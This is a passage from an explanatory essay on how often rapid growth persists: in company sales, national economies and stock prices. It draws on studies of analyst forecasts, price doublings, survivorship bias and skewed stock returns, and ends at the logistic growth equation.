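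Chan and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by stock analysts' long-term earnings growth forecasts from 1982 onward. In the top fifth, the median forecast was 22.4% a year, but median growth over the next five years was 9.5% a year. In the bottom fifth, the figures were 6% and 2%. Forecasts were too high in every group, and the gap between the top and bottom fifths was 7.5 percentage points, compared with the 16.4 analysts expected. Bordalo and colleagues found a similar shortfall among the companies with the highest forecasts.

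Even the 7.5-point gap overstates the analysts' skill. A company that pays out less of its profit keeps more to invest, so its earnings per share should grow faster even if the company has no special talent. The top fifth paid dividends of about 0.1% of the share price and the bottom fifth about 6%. That 5.9-point difference means a forecaster who looked only at dividends would have predicted most of the gap. Analysts did better over short periods. In the first year after the forecasts, median earnings growth was 18.3% in the top fifth and 5.1% in the bottom fifth.

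Sales are easier to forecast than profits. In the Ben Graham Centre for Value Investing presentation, the median forecast for revenue growth over three years was 7.1% a year, and the result was 5.7%. For pre-tax profit, the forecast was 15.1% and the result was 5.0%. Analysts could also rank companies reasonably well by revenue growth. Of the companies they placed in the top fifth, 48% ended up there, compared with 20% for random guesses.

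That ranking skill complicates the claim by Mauboussin and colleagues that analysts are overconfident. Their evidence is that forecasts of three-year sales growth for about 1,000 of the world's largest companies had a standard deviation of 8.3 points in 2016, compared with 18.7 for actual growth since 1950. But even perfect forecasts would vary less from company to company than the results do, because a forecast is an average over possible outcomes. Forecasts based only on past growth and the regression rule, with r at 0.17, would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The much wider spread of analysts' forecasts is justified only to the extent that analysts know things about companies that past growth doesn't reveal.

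Investors did no better than analysts at identifying lasting growth. Chan and colleagues looked at companies whose earnings growth beat the median five years in a row. Before the streak, their share prices were ordinary relative to the accounting value of their assets. By the end, these companies were more expensive on that measure than any other group in the study, even though a streak is almost no help in predicting earnings growth over the next five years.

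### National economies

Countries might seem more likely than companies to keep up a growth rate, because competitors rarely put a country out of business, and its schools, laws and location change slowly or not at all. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) tested whether countries do keep up their growth rates, using GDP per person (yearly output divided by population) for up to 142 countries.

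They measured the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in a later one:

| Gap between the decades | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None (1950s with 1960s, and so on) | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades | −0.02 to 0.15 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so countries' growth in one decade accounts for 6% to 13% of the differences in their growth during the next, and for almost none of the differences 20 years after that. The correlation between neighboring decades was weakest for the most recent pair, the 1990s and 2000s. In a 1993 paper with William Easterly and Michael Kremer, Pritchett and Summers had found similar correlations of 0.21 between the 1960s and 1970s and 0.31 between the 1970s and 1980s.

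Growth over 20-year periods, which smooths out booms and recessions, persists a little better. The correlation between neighboring periods ranged from 0.26 to 0.46, but it was 0.05 between periods with a 20-year gap between them.

Pritchett and Summers conclude that a country's climate, culture and institutions probably affect how rich it becomes more than how fast it is growing at any given time. Those features last, so if they set the growth rate, it should last too, but it doesn't.

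Their simplest forecasting equation, fitted to growth in the 1990s and 2000s, is

growth next decade = 2.3% + 0.205 × growth last decade

Naive extrapolation amounts to replacing the 2.3% with zero and the 0.205 with 1. A country that has been growing at 9% a year gets a forecast of 4.1% for the next decade, and putting 4.1% back into the equation gives 3.1% for the decade after. GDP per person would roughly double in 20 years. At a steady 9% it would grow 5.6x. (Other versions of the equation also take account of how rich the country already is, since poor countries have more room to catch up.)

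Official forecasts in 2012 leaned towards extrapolating recent growth. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expected GDP per person to grow 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India from 2011 to 2030. In 2010, the economist Robert Fogel predicted that China's GDP would reach $123 trillion by 2040. Pritchett and Summers calculated that if China's recent growth continued, its GDP would rise from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033, or 6.7x in 20 years. Historically, growth in GDP per person had averaged 2% a year with a standard deviation of 2 points, so two more decades at 9% would be an extreme outlier.

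*US Economists Warn on China, India Growth Slowdown* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports that the economists thought China and India were more likely to slow toward 2% a year than to keep up their pace. They also warned that the slowdown might be abrupt. Growth in developing countries tends to switch suddenly between fast and slow spells, and fast-growing countries are more likely to drop to slower growth than to jump to even faster growth. The economists thought China's state control, corruption and authoritarian government made a sudden drop even more likely, though not inevitable.

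Growth since then has been between the two forecasts. China's official growth rate was about 7% a year in the mid-2010s and about 5% in 2023 and 2024, well below the extrapolation but also well above 2%. India's economy shrank in the pandemic year of 2020 but has grown by more than 6% in most other years. For China, a forecast midway between the two would have been about right. For India, extrapolation has been more accurate so far, though the 20-year forecasts still have several years to run.

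China and India are a poor test of a rule that describes 142 countries, because they are only two cases and both had already broken it. Growth sped up in both around the 1980s and again in the 1990s, which Pritchett and Summers call surprising given the usual pattern. Their equation, applied to China in 1990 or 2000, would have forecast a slowdown that didn't come. It is still likely to give a better forecast than extrapolation for a country picked at random.

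### When the past is a poor guide

Amazon is the best-known company to beat the odds. In March 2017 The Economist asked whether investors were too optimistic about it, and cited an analyst who expected its sales to grow 16% a year through 2025, from $136 billion to $517 billion. The article also cited Mauboussin's finding that no company with $100 billion or more in sales had ever grown that fast for that long. Amazon reported sales of $514 billion for 2022, nearly matching the 2025 forecast three years early.

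That works out at about 25% a year for six years, or more than 20% after inflation. Analysts had watched Amazon beat every precedent, and in 2021 they expected it to do so by slightly more than it did. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) gives the consensus forecast at the time as 27.6% a year for the same six years.

To explain Amazon's growth, Mauboussin and Callahan argue that companies now invest more in intangible assets, such as software, brands and drug formulas, than in buildings and machines. Only one company can use a given factory at a time, but making another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so a successful software company can grow faster than a successful carmaker. Intangible assets can also lose their value quickly when something better comes along. BlackBerry's revenue, for example, fell by 26.7% a year in the decade to February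 2021. If this explanation is right, the range of growth rates should be getting wider at both ends.

A study of American companies from 1984 to 2020 compared industries that rely heavily on intangible assets with industries that don't. Median sales growth over five years, before adjusting for inflation, was 10.4% a year in healthcare, 7.9% in technology, 6.0% in consumer businesses and 5.0% in manufacturing. The spread of growth rates followed the same order, from a standard deviation of 30.6 percentage points in healthcare to 13.1 in manufacturing.

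This is decent evidence that the industry belongs in the reference class, but weaker evidence that base rates have shifted over time, because it compares industries over the whole period rather than early years with late ones. Within technology, larger companies still tended to grow more slowly. The median company that started with less than $1 billion in sales grew 8.4% a year over ten years, while the median one that started above $100 billion grew 2.0%, though the second figure is based on only 34 ten-year periods.

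A base rate of zero is hard to use because something that has never happened may still be possible. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, whose forecast of 108% annual growth from 2024 to 2029 has no precedent among public companies of its starting size. The paper mentions a rule of thumb for such cases, which is to use 3/N, where N is the number of past cases. If an event has probability p each time, the chance of never seeing it in N independent tries is (1 − p)^N. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, so a higher p would be hard to reconcile with the record.

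The ceiling assumes that the periods are independent, and many are not. The data for American companies with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion contain 18,897 five-year periods from only 2,229 companies, so each company appears more than eight times on average, often in overlapping years. Counting periods gives a ceiling of 0.016%, and counting companies gives 0.13%. The same problem affects the size table's row for companies with more than $50 billion in sales, none of which grew more than 20% a year for ten years. With 1,099 periods, the ceiling is about 0.3%. If those companies repeat as often as the American ones do, there are only about 130 separate cases, and the ceiling rises to about 2%.

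## After a price has doubled, what usually happens next?

A company's past growth is a weak guide to its future sales, and a past rise in its share price is an even weaker guide to its future share price, because the current price already reflects investors' forecasts.

Suppose a share costs $100 and pays no dividends, and news convinces everyone that it will be worth $600 in ten years. If investors require a return of 8% a year, they will pay up to 600 / 1.08^10, or $278, for it now, and competition among them raises the price to that level almost at once. The price has multiplied by 2.8 in a few days. Anyone who buys at $278 can expect only 8% a year, or 2.2x in ten years, even if everyone is right about the $600.

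In the CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Financial Market History* (2016), the economist Eugene White gives the general rule:

P = D(1) / (1 + r) + D(2) / (1 + r)^2 + D(3) / (1 + r)^3 + …

A stock's price depends on the dividends investors expect and the return they require. It doubles when investors raise their dividend forecasts or accept a lower return. If the new forecasts are sound, the next change in price depends on news that has not arrived yet, so the last doubling does not help predict it.

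Investors tend to expect too much after good returns, so their forecasts may not be sound. If these expectations push prices too high, prices should tend to fall after a doubling. Researchers have tested this by collecting every doubling they could find and recording what prices did next.

### National stock markets

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, compiled yearly returns in dollars for 41 stock markets between 1900 and 2014. The data include markets that closed after wars and revolutions, such as those of St Petersburg and Shanghai, with a loss of 100% for their shareholders. In 72 cases a market at least doubled within a calendar year. (The American market never did; its best year was a gain of 63%.) The final version of the study, a chapter in the CFA Institute Research Foundation book, gives these results:

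| Starting point | Doubled the next year | Halved the next year | At least doubled after five years | At least halved after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year | 2.1% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 6.3% |
| After doubling in one year (72 cases) | 8.3% | 4.2% | 26.4% | 15.3% |
| After doubling over three years (460 cases) | 3.7% | 4.6% | 21.7% | 10.4% |

After a market doubled in one year, both another doubling and a halving became more likely the next year, as one would expect in volatile markets. Over five years, the chance of doubling again was about the same as at any other time, while the chance of halving was more than twice as high. Most of the 72 markets did neither. The median market rose 36% in five years, or about 6% a year, and 25 markets ended lower than they began. Extrapolating the doubling over those five years would have produced a forecast of 32x, but the best performer, West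 Germany after 1949, reached 8.1x.

The one-year figures rest on only nine markets, six that doubled again and three that halved, and they changed between drafts. Goetzmann's December 2015 draft counted 58 doublings, after which four markets halved the next year and four doubled again (6.9% each). Over five years, 17% halved and 22% doubled. Returns are lower in the draft, averaging 9% a year for the United States against 13% in the final version, probably because only the draft adjusted for inflation. The five-year pattern is more reliable because in both versions a boom at least doubled the chance of halving, and doubling was still more common than halving.

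Even the five-year pattern rests on fewer than 72 separate tests, because 17 of the doublings happened in 1933, 1985 or 1986, when a falling dollar raised the dollar value of foreign shares. Of the 11 markets that halved over five years, four went through the Depression or the Second World War, which their earlier booms did not cause.

Goetzmann mainly argues that famous crashes have led people to overestimate how often booms end badly, and that this mistake does harm. In Genoa, shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, which managed government debt, doubled in 1602. The dividend yield fell from 3% to 1.5%, so investors were paying twice as much for the same dividends, which looks like a textbook bubble. But the price did not return to its old level until 1683, and an investor who sold in 1603 would have missed a 20-year boom.

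### American industries

Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He doubts that bubbles in this sense exist, arguing that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this claim on 48 American industries in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018).

"Bubbles for Fama" examines industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the stock market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, it also requires a gain of at least 50% over five years. This leaves 40 cases between 1928 and 2012. The paper defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point within the next two years. Falls that large happen to 14% of industries in an ordinary two-year period.

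It happened to 21 of the 40. Those industries lost 42% on average over the two years, and the other 19 gained 46%, so the two groups cancel out almost exactly. The average return for all 40 was 0%, the same as the market's. Fama is therefore right that a doubling alone does not predict unusually low returns compared with the market, although it does predict a much higher chance of a crash. The chance rises with the size of the gain:

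| Gain over two years, outright and relative to the market | Cases | Crashed within two years | Beat Treasury bills by 40 points or more over two years | Average two-year return relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3 points |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1 |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0 |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14 |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10 |

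The negative averages in the last two rows come from few cases and are only marginally significant.

Matching the market still meant poor returns, because the market itself was roughly flat in the two years after these booms. The 40 industries did 10 percentage points worse than Treasury bills (short-term government debt), whereas an average industry beats them by 21 points over two years. However, many of the booms came in clusters, such as four industries in 1928 and 1929 and several technology industries in 1999, so the poor market returns reflect a handful of episodes.

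Even an investor who knew that a crash was coming would have struggled to time it. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked, about six months later. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999 and then gained 113% over 17 months. By March 2001 they were 32% below their March 1999 price, so someone who sold at the first signal would have missed the gain but still done better than someone who held throughout.

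### Warning signs in a boom

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the booms that crashed with those that didn't. Crashes were more likely when share prices had become more volatile over the past year, when newer companies had risen more than older ones, and when the rise had sped up toward the end. In the booms that crashed, 34% of companies had been issuing new shares, compared with 22% in the others. Before crashes, share prices also tended to be high relative to the accounting value of the companies' assets, and the whole stock market tended to be expensive relative to its earnings.

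Heavy trading did not help predict a crash, because trading was just as heavy in the booms that lasted. Sales growth did not help either, at least in the American data. Nearly all of these industries had rising sales, so pointing to rising sales is a weak defense of a high share price.

With 11 features and only 40 cases, some of the differences could easily be luck. When Greenwood and colleagues applied the strictest standard correction for testing many features at once, only the acceleration in prices remained significant in the American data, and at a fairly lenient threshold. It is some reassurance that most of the same warning signs appeared in their foreign data, which covered 107 similar booms in 31 countries between 1987 and 2012, of which 53 crashed. But several of those booms were local versions of a worldwide one, such as the boom in internet shares, so they are not a fully independent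 check.

The signs were better at identifying a dangerous time to own any shares than at identifying an industry that would lag the rest, so moving money from a booming industry into Treasury bills worked better than moving it into other stocks. No strategy did reliably better over one year. Some did over two years, but Greenwood and colleagues chose the signals after seeing which ones had worked.

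The 53% crash rate and Goetzmann's 4% measure different things. Goetzmann compares the value of a market on two dates. A market that triples and then loses 60% ends 20% higher, so Goetzmann would count it as a gain, while Greenwood and colleagues would count a crash. Greenwood and colleagues also study industries, which are less diversified than national markets.

Researchers still disagree about what an investor should do with these odds. Goetzmann emphasizes that after a three-year boom a market was twice as likely to double again as to halve, so people who avoid booms give up returns. Greenwood and colleagues emphasize that the risk of a crash is visible in advance, though they also warn that betting on a crash is dangerous. A long-term investor with no debts can give more weight to the average return, but someone who may have to sell within two years should care more about the crash rate.

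A forecaster who expects a doubled price to double again will usually be wrong. Only 3 of the 40 industries gained another 100% in the following two years, and only 6 of the 72 national markets doubled again in the following year. A collapse is not certain either, since 19 of the industries did not collapse and 61 of the national markets had not halved five years later.

### Growing sixfold as a whole index

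The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, has returned 10.8% a year since 1957 with dividends included (Vörös 2025, *Rallies, Records and Relentless Restlessness*). At that rate, money grows 2.8x in a decade. An investor who expects 6x from a broad index in ten years because it has happened before would need a return of 19.6% a year.

Since 1926, the index and its 90-company predecessor have reached 6x over ten calendar years only once, returning about 6.2x from 1949 to 1958. The index returned about 2.6x over the next ten years, close to the long-run average. It returned about 5.8x from 1989 to 1998, but investors lost about 13% from 1999 to 2008. Two cases are too few to give a base rate for what follows a great decade, but in neither case was the next decade nearly as good.

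Recent ten-year returns have been high, though well short of 6x. The S&P 500 returned 14.17% a year over the ten years to April 1, 2026, or 3.8x (YCharts, 2026). Four months earlier, the ten-year figure was 14.63% a year, or 3.9x (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *S&P 500*, 2025). Without dividends, the index gained 258% in the ten years to January 2026, compared with a long-run average of 120% (YCharts, *S&P 500 10 Year Return*, 2026).

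Much of that gain came at the end. According to Silverblatt's *Market Attributes* (2025), the index returned 23% a year from 2023 through 2025. That is 86% over three years, just short of Goetzmann's definition of a three-year boom. After such booms, about one market in five doubled again within five years, and one in ten halved. The American examples in Goetzmann's 2015 draft did worse. Five years after the three-year booms that ended in 1928, 1935 and 1997, the market was worth 0.64, 1.04 and 0.85 times its value at the end of the boom, adjusted for inflation.

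The arithmetic of a 6x return in ten years also shows why it is rare for a whole market. Dividends have lately added about two points a year to the index's return, so prices would have to rise about 17.5% a year, or 5x over the decade. If company profits grew in line with an economy expanding 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, they would rise only 1.6x. Either profits would have to triple relative to the economy, or investors would have to pay three times as much for each dollar of profit. Even in Japan's bubble, the price of a dollar of profit rose only 1.9x in five years.

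## Why do success stories make lasting growth look common?

Sales at large companies grow 6x in a decade only about one time in 22, but most people judge how long growth lasts from companies they have heard of, which are mostly ones that did well. Lasting growth looks common because people count only the companies that lasted, choose companies because they succeeded, and pick a chart's starting date after seeing where the growth began.

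### Counting only the companies that lasted

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be counted. Chan and colleagues studied about 2,900 American companies in an average year, of which an average of 1,265 survived the next ten years. The top tenth of the survivors raised their sales per share by more than 18% a year, or 5.2x in ten years. Such growth therefore looks like a one-in-ten event, but those roughly 126 companies are only 4.4% of the 2,900 that an investor could have bought at the start.

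The 4.4% is probably a little low because the 2,900 is an average over starting years up to 1997, when the data covered nearly 7,000 companies, while ten-year growth can be measured only from starting years up to 1988, when it covered fewer. In a comparison that uses matching years, 26% of the companies alive after five years were gone by the tenth. If companies disappeared at the same rate in the first five years, about 55% lasted all ten, and the share that grew 5.2x was about 5.5%.

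Mergers make the count harder to interpret. Some companies disappear because they go bankrupt, and others because a competitor buys them, in which case the business may keep growing under another name. Treating every missing company as a failure gives 5.5%, and assuming the missing ones would have done as well as the survivors gives 10%, so the true figure is between the two.

Chan and colleagues compared the survivors with companies that lasted five years but not ten. Median sales growth was 10.9% a year for the survivors and 8.4% for the others, which would compound to 2.8x and 2.2x over a decade. The fastest 2% grew by more than 37.6% a year among the survivors and 36.8% among the others, so some of the companies that disappeared had been growing very quickly. Looking only at survivors therefore exaggerates the growth of a typical company more than it exaggerates the odds of spectacular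 growth. But the comparison leaves out companies that disappeared within five years, which may include many of the worst failures.

### Starting the clock after the growth

The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder says in *Can You Identify Winning Stocks in Advance?* (Lefkovitz, 2026) that Apple and Amazon shares each fell by about 90% when the internet bubble burst. A chart that starts at the bottom of such a fall shows a 10x gain by the time the price returns to its old peak, even though someone who bought at that peak has made nothing.

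The same error can affect careful statistics. *Do Cash Flows of Growth Stocks Really Grow Faster?* (Chen, 2017) compares "growth stocks", which are expensive relative to the accounting value of the company's assets, with "value stocks", which are cheap by the same measure. For each June from 1963 to 2001, Chen simulated investing $100 in the most expensive fifth of shares and $100 in the cheapest fifth, then tracked the inflation-adjusted earnings behind each investment.

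| | Year before purchase | First year after | Second year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stocks | $4.63 | $4.88 | up 1.1% |
| Value stocks | $5.54 | $4.10 | up 45.8% |

The first column shows what the companies earned before the investor owned them, so comparing it with the second makes growth stocks look far better, with a gain of 5% against a fall of 26% for value stocks. Chen calls this distortion look-back bias. From the second year, growth stocks' advantage is gone. This doesn't show that value stocks grow faster, because most of their jump that year came from loss-making companies losing less, and the gap between the two groups could be chance.

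Dividends have grown modestly faster for growth stocks than for value stocks. From the first to the tenth year after purchase, growth stocks' dividends rose 4.0% a year after inflation, against 1.1% for value stocks. Chen puts the long-run difference at about 2 points a year, while one influential theory of why value stocks earn higher returns assumes 19 points. But between 1926 and 1962, value stocks' dividends grew faster.

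Survivorship bias also affects these comparisons. Researchers usually need dividends in two consecutive years to measure dividend growth, so companies that leave the stock market drop out. Measured this way, growth stocks have faster dividend growth even ten years later. When Chen counted the money shareholders received when a company left the market as a final dividend, the pattern reversed from the third year onward. This correction is drastic because a buyout worth 30 years of dividends counts as a 30-fold increase, and the calculation weights tiny and giant companies equally. In portfolios weighted by company size, correcting for survivorship changed the numbers but not the overall pattern.

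### How few companies make the market's gains

Share returns are even more lopsided than company growth. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) calculated that 29,081 American companies earned their shareholders $91 trillion more from 1926 to 2025 than the same money would have earned in Treasury bills. About 59% of the companies did worse than Treasury bills, by a total of $10.7 trillion, and another 37% gained just enough to offset that shortfall. The remaining 1,082 companies, or 3.7%, account for the entire $91 trillion, and 46 of them account for half. In Bessembinder's 2018 study, which used data through 2016, 89 companies accounted for half of the total.

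Not all shares outside the 3.7% were bad investments. Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* (2026) reports that 41% of the stocks beat Treasury bills. The result also depends on the period. The median stock's return per decade averaged 64% in the first six decades but only 6% in the last four, partly because many small, young companies that joined the market in the 1970s and 1980s did not survive.

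Chance alone can produce a lopsided market. Suppose each of 1,024 identical shares rises 60% or falls 40% every year, with equal odds. After ten years, the average share should be worth 2.6 times its starting price, but a share with five good years and five bad ones will have lost 18%. About 176 shares, or 17%, will have had at least seven good years. They will have grown 5.8x or more and will hold 72% of the total value. One share will have grown about 110x. These winners have the same prospects as any other share in the next decade.

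Real companies differ, and luck doesn't fully explain their success. Bessembinder found that the best-performing stocks of each decade were mainly those whose income grew quickly during that same decade. But that growth is only visible afterward, and Bessembinder found no reliable way to forecast the winners from earlier market and accounting data.

Altria, the tobacco company formerly called Philip Morris, turned each dollar invested in 1926 into $4.4 million by 2025, the largest total return of any American stock. That is 16.5% a year, or about 4.6x per decade, which may be slower than many people would expect. Among the 30 stocks with the largest total returns, the median return was 13% a year and the average time on the market was 94 years. A famous multiplier may therefore come more from how long a stock grew than from how fast, and it gives little reason to expect 6x in any particular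 ten years.

### Books about great companies

Business books often choose companies by their outcomes. Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (2001) looked for companies whose shares had done no better than the market for 15 years and then returned at least three times as much as the market over the next 15. Collins also chose the start date in hindsight, because the "great" period begins when the share price took off.

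Collins found 11 such companies. Two of them collapsed in 2008, when the electronics retailer Circuit City filed for bankruptcy and the US government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Judging the book only by Circuit City, or only by Philip Morris, which was also among the 11, would repeat the mistake of choosing cases by how they turned out.

Michael Raynor and colleagues, writing in the Ivey Business Journal, tested whether the companies in 11 such studies had done better than luck could explain. They ranked all companies on American stock exchanges each year from 1966 to 2006 by return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what a company owns. After adjusting for industry, size and other factors, they divided the companies into ten equal groups and calculated how often a company moved from one group to another. A company in the top group had a 49% chance of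 being there again the next year. They then simulated the 41 years a thousand times, assigning each company to a group each year at random according to these odds.

Next they compared the real records with the simulated ones:

| Study | Companies praised | Companies tested | Passed the lenient test | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In Search of Excellence* | 14 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| *Built to Last* | 18 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
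| *Good to Great* | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| *What Really Works* | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| All 11 studies | 228 | 150 | 82 | 30 |

A company passes the lenient test if a single company would be unlikely to achieve its record by luck. The strict test also accounts for the number of companies in the data, because many of the more than 17,000 will have excellent records by chance. A company with ten years of data can pass the lenient test by spending four years in the top group, but more than half the companies that do so are probably just lucky. To pass the strict test, it has to be in the top group all ten years.

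Raynor and colleagues say that 30 of the 228 companies stood out, but they tested only 150, so one in five is a fairer summary. Luck could explain the record of a company that failed the test, but the result doesn't prove that the company was lucky. Some companies could also be exceptional in sales growth or share returns, which the test doesn't measure.

Phil Rosenzweig's *The Halo Effect* (2007) criticizes the other half of the method, the descriptions of what great companies do. Researchers often learn about a company's culture and leadership from press articles and interviews. People who know a company is thriving tend to describe its leaders as bold and its staff as committed, but they may call the same leaders reckless when profits fall. Their descriptions therefore reflect the success they are supposed to explain.

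### What the failures would have shown

An accurate description of successful companies can still lead to bad advice if nobody looks at the companies that did the same things and failed. Jerker Denrell, a researcher at Stanford, calls this the undersampling of failure. Companies with unsuccessful strategies close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Organizations similarly promote managers with good results and remove those with bad results, so ambitious employees who copy the people at the top may be copying risks that ended other people's careers.

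Suppose 100 careful companies all survive and double their sales in ten years. Another 100 borrow heavily to expand, and 20 grow their sales 6x while 80 go bankrupt. The heavy borrowers do worse as a group, averaging only 1.2x when the bankrupt companies count as zero. But among the 120 surviving companies, every borrower has grown 6x and every careful company has grown 2x. A researcher who studied only those 120 would conclude that borrowing triples growth.

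The most extreme successes can be especially misleading. According to *A normative theory of luck* (2023), a 2012 model by Denrell and Chengwei Liu implies that exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where early gains lead to further gains. For example, a very well-run bakery chain might grow 3x, while a messaging app that gets ahead early by luck might grow 50x because people join the app their friends use. The bakery chain's growth would then be better evidence of good management than the app's.

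Luck may explain less at the very top than the 2012 model suggests, at least in academic publishing. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations*, an editorial, describes a study in which Liu and Tsay compared academic papers' citations with other researchers' opinions of their quality. The gap between the two was widest among moderately successful papers, while the most cited papers tended to have both early recognition and high quality. But a sales forecaster wants to predict growth rather than judge merit, and an app that took the lead by luck may still keep it.

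The same problems apply to studies of stocks that rose a hundredfold, such as Christopher Mayer's *100 Baggers* (2015). These studies describe features the winners shared, like a small starting size, a founder in charge or high profits reinvested in the business. But an investor needs to know what share of companies with those features rose a hundredfold. If one company in 100 does so, and a feature is present in 90% of those winners and 30% of the others, then among 10,000 companies, 90 winners and 2,970 others have it. A company with the feature therefore has only about a 3% chance of becoming a winner.

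Time matters here too. At Altria's 16.5% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 30 years.

### The growth investors' reply

Many investors know that big winners are rare but still think they are worth searching for. A share bought with the investor's own money can lose at most 100%, but it can gain far more. If a few shares produce most of the market's gains, missing one can cost more than owning several failures.

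Baillie Gifford, a Scottish investment firm, has made this argument for years. In 2014 its fund manager Tom Slater studied shares in the S&P 500 from 1984 to 2013. About 20% of the companies produced half the return, and only 5% of stocks rose at least fivefold in any five-year period. In *Back to Blue Sky and Base Rates*, Slater (2025) repeated the analysis for a broader index and the following decade. Again about 20% of the companies produced half the return, and the top 5% returned at least 4.5x. Slater also describes some of the firm's own investments, including Convoy, a trucking company, and Northvolt, a battery maker, which both went to zero, and big winners such as SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares the firm bought in 2016.

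The rarity of large multipliers does not by itself make it irrational to look for them. Suppose 5% of shares return 6x in five years and the rest return 1.3x on average. Someone who picks shares at random can expect about 1.54x, or 8.9% a year. An investor who finds the 6x shares twice as often can expect 1.77x, or 12.1% a year. That investor would beat the market by more than three points a year, even though nine out of ten picks would still disappoint.

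The lopsided returns alone give the investor no advantage, however. Someone choosing 20 of these shares at random has a 36% chance of owning no winners, in which case the expected return is only 1.3x. The expected return is higher than the market's only if the investor is better than chance at finding winners and share prices don't already reflect that skill. In this example, paying 15% more for the chosen shares would wipe out the advantage.

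Investors also have to keep a winning stock through large falls to earn its full gain. In Bessembinder's data, the best stocks of a decade suffered falls averaging roughly 35% during that decade and more than 50% in the decade before. An investor who sells a future winner after a large loss still bears the losses on other stocks but misses the gain that was supposed to offset them.

Critics object that finding winners in old data doesn't mean investors can find them in advance. Morningstar (2021) reports that Dickson of Albert Bridge, an investment firm that prefers cheaper shares, called Baillie Gifford's reasoning an "after-the-fact diagnosis" and terrible advice for anyone without a time machine. In Morrow (2026), *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, Bessembinder similarly says the crucial question for investors is whether they have the skill to pick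 winners. Bessembinder thinks the findings can support owning the whole market for most people and owning a few shares for someone with a real talent for choosing them.

According to Morningstar's *Only 2.4% of companies deliver all net shareholder wealth*, Baillie Gifford also financed Bessembinder's global study, which covered more than 64,000 stocks from 1991 to 2020. The funding is a reason to check how the firm uses the results, but Bessembinder's earlier American data already showed the lopsided returns.

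It is unclear from the firm's returns whether it has the necessary skill. Slater manages Scottish Mortgage, an investment trust whose shares gained 68% in the five years to March 2025, while its holdings gained 87% and a world share index gained 99%. Those five years include a boom in growth stocks and a severe slump, so a different starting date could give a different result. Slater also treats the trust's survival for more than a century as evidence that it can get through hard times, but that is weak evidence without knowing what happened to similar trusts that closed. Bessembinder, recalling work by Fama and French, told Lefkovitz that it might take nearly 100 years of returns to identify a skilled manager from the data alone.

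Even if growth investors are right about all this, naive extrapolation is no safer. Their argument supports looking for companies that will grow 6x, while expecting most of their choices to fail. Predicting that a company that has already grown 6x will do so again requires separate evidence.

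## What makes growth slow down, and when does it keep going?

Growth lasts as long as its causes do, so anyone forecasting a second 6x increase needs to know what produced the first. Growth slows for a handful of common reasons, and a forecaster can check each one separately.

Growth can slow because most potential buyers already own the product. Smartphone makers shipped about 300 million phones in 2010 and 1.47 billion in 2016, according to the research firm IDC, and they have not matched that number since. By 2016 most people who could afford a smartphone had one, and they were keeping their phones for longer. Sales of a durable product can fall even while the number of owners is rising, because people who already own one buy again only when they replace it.

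Growth can slow because an input runs short. American oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to about 5 million by 2008 as the easily drilled fields ran down. Then drillers learned to get oil out of shale, and production passed the old record in 2018, so the shortage had depended on the drilling methods of the time.

Growth can slow when competitors enter and reduce the return a company earns on new investment. If a company funds its own expansion, its profits grow at roughly the share of profit it reinvests times that return. A company that reinvests two-thirds of its profit at a 30% return grows 20% a year. If rivals force it to cut prices and the return drops to 12%, it grows 8% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Competitive Advantage Period*, argue that competition and maturing markets eventually push this return down to the cost of capital, which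 is what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. They estimate that most share prices imply this will take 5 to 20 years, but it often happens faster. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Fighting the Gravity of Average Performance*, which draws on 22,000 companies over four decades, reports that only 17% of those well ahead of their sector stayed ahead for the next five years. Groupon, which sold daily discount vouchers, increased its revenue about 5x in 2011, when it already had hundreds of imitators. Its revenue grew 45% in 2012 and 10% in 2013.

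Growth can slow when it comes from a one-time change. The video-call company Zoom multiplied its revenue by 4.3 in the year to January 2021, when the pandemic sent office workers and schoolchildren home. People could only move their meetings online once, and over the next four years Zoom multiplied its revenue by a total of about 1.8.

A poorer country can grow quickly by adopting methods that richer countries already use, but this growth slows as it catches up. In 1950 Japan's output per person was about 20% of America's, by Angus Maddison's estimates, so it could in principle grow 5x just by adopting existing methods. It grew about 8% a year until 1973. By 1990 it had reached about 81% of the American level, which left room for only 1.2x from catching up. Investors who extrapolated Japan's growth in 1989 were projecting a catch-up that was almost complete, and growth in the 1990s was about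 1% a year.

### The logistic curve

Full markets, scarce inputs and catching up tend to slow growth gradually, as the remaining room shrinks. The simplest equation with this property is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed for populations in the 1830s:

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/K)

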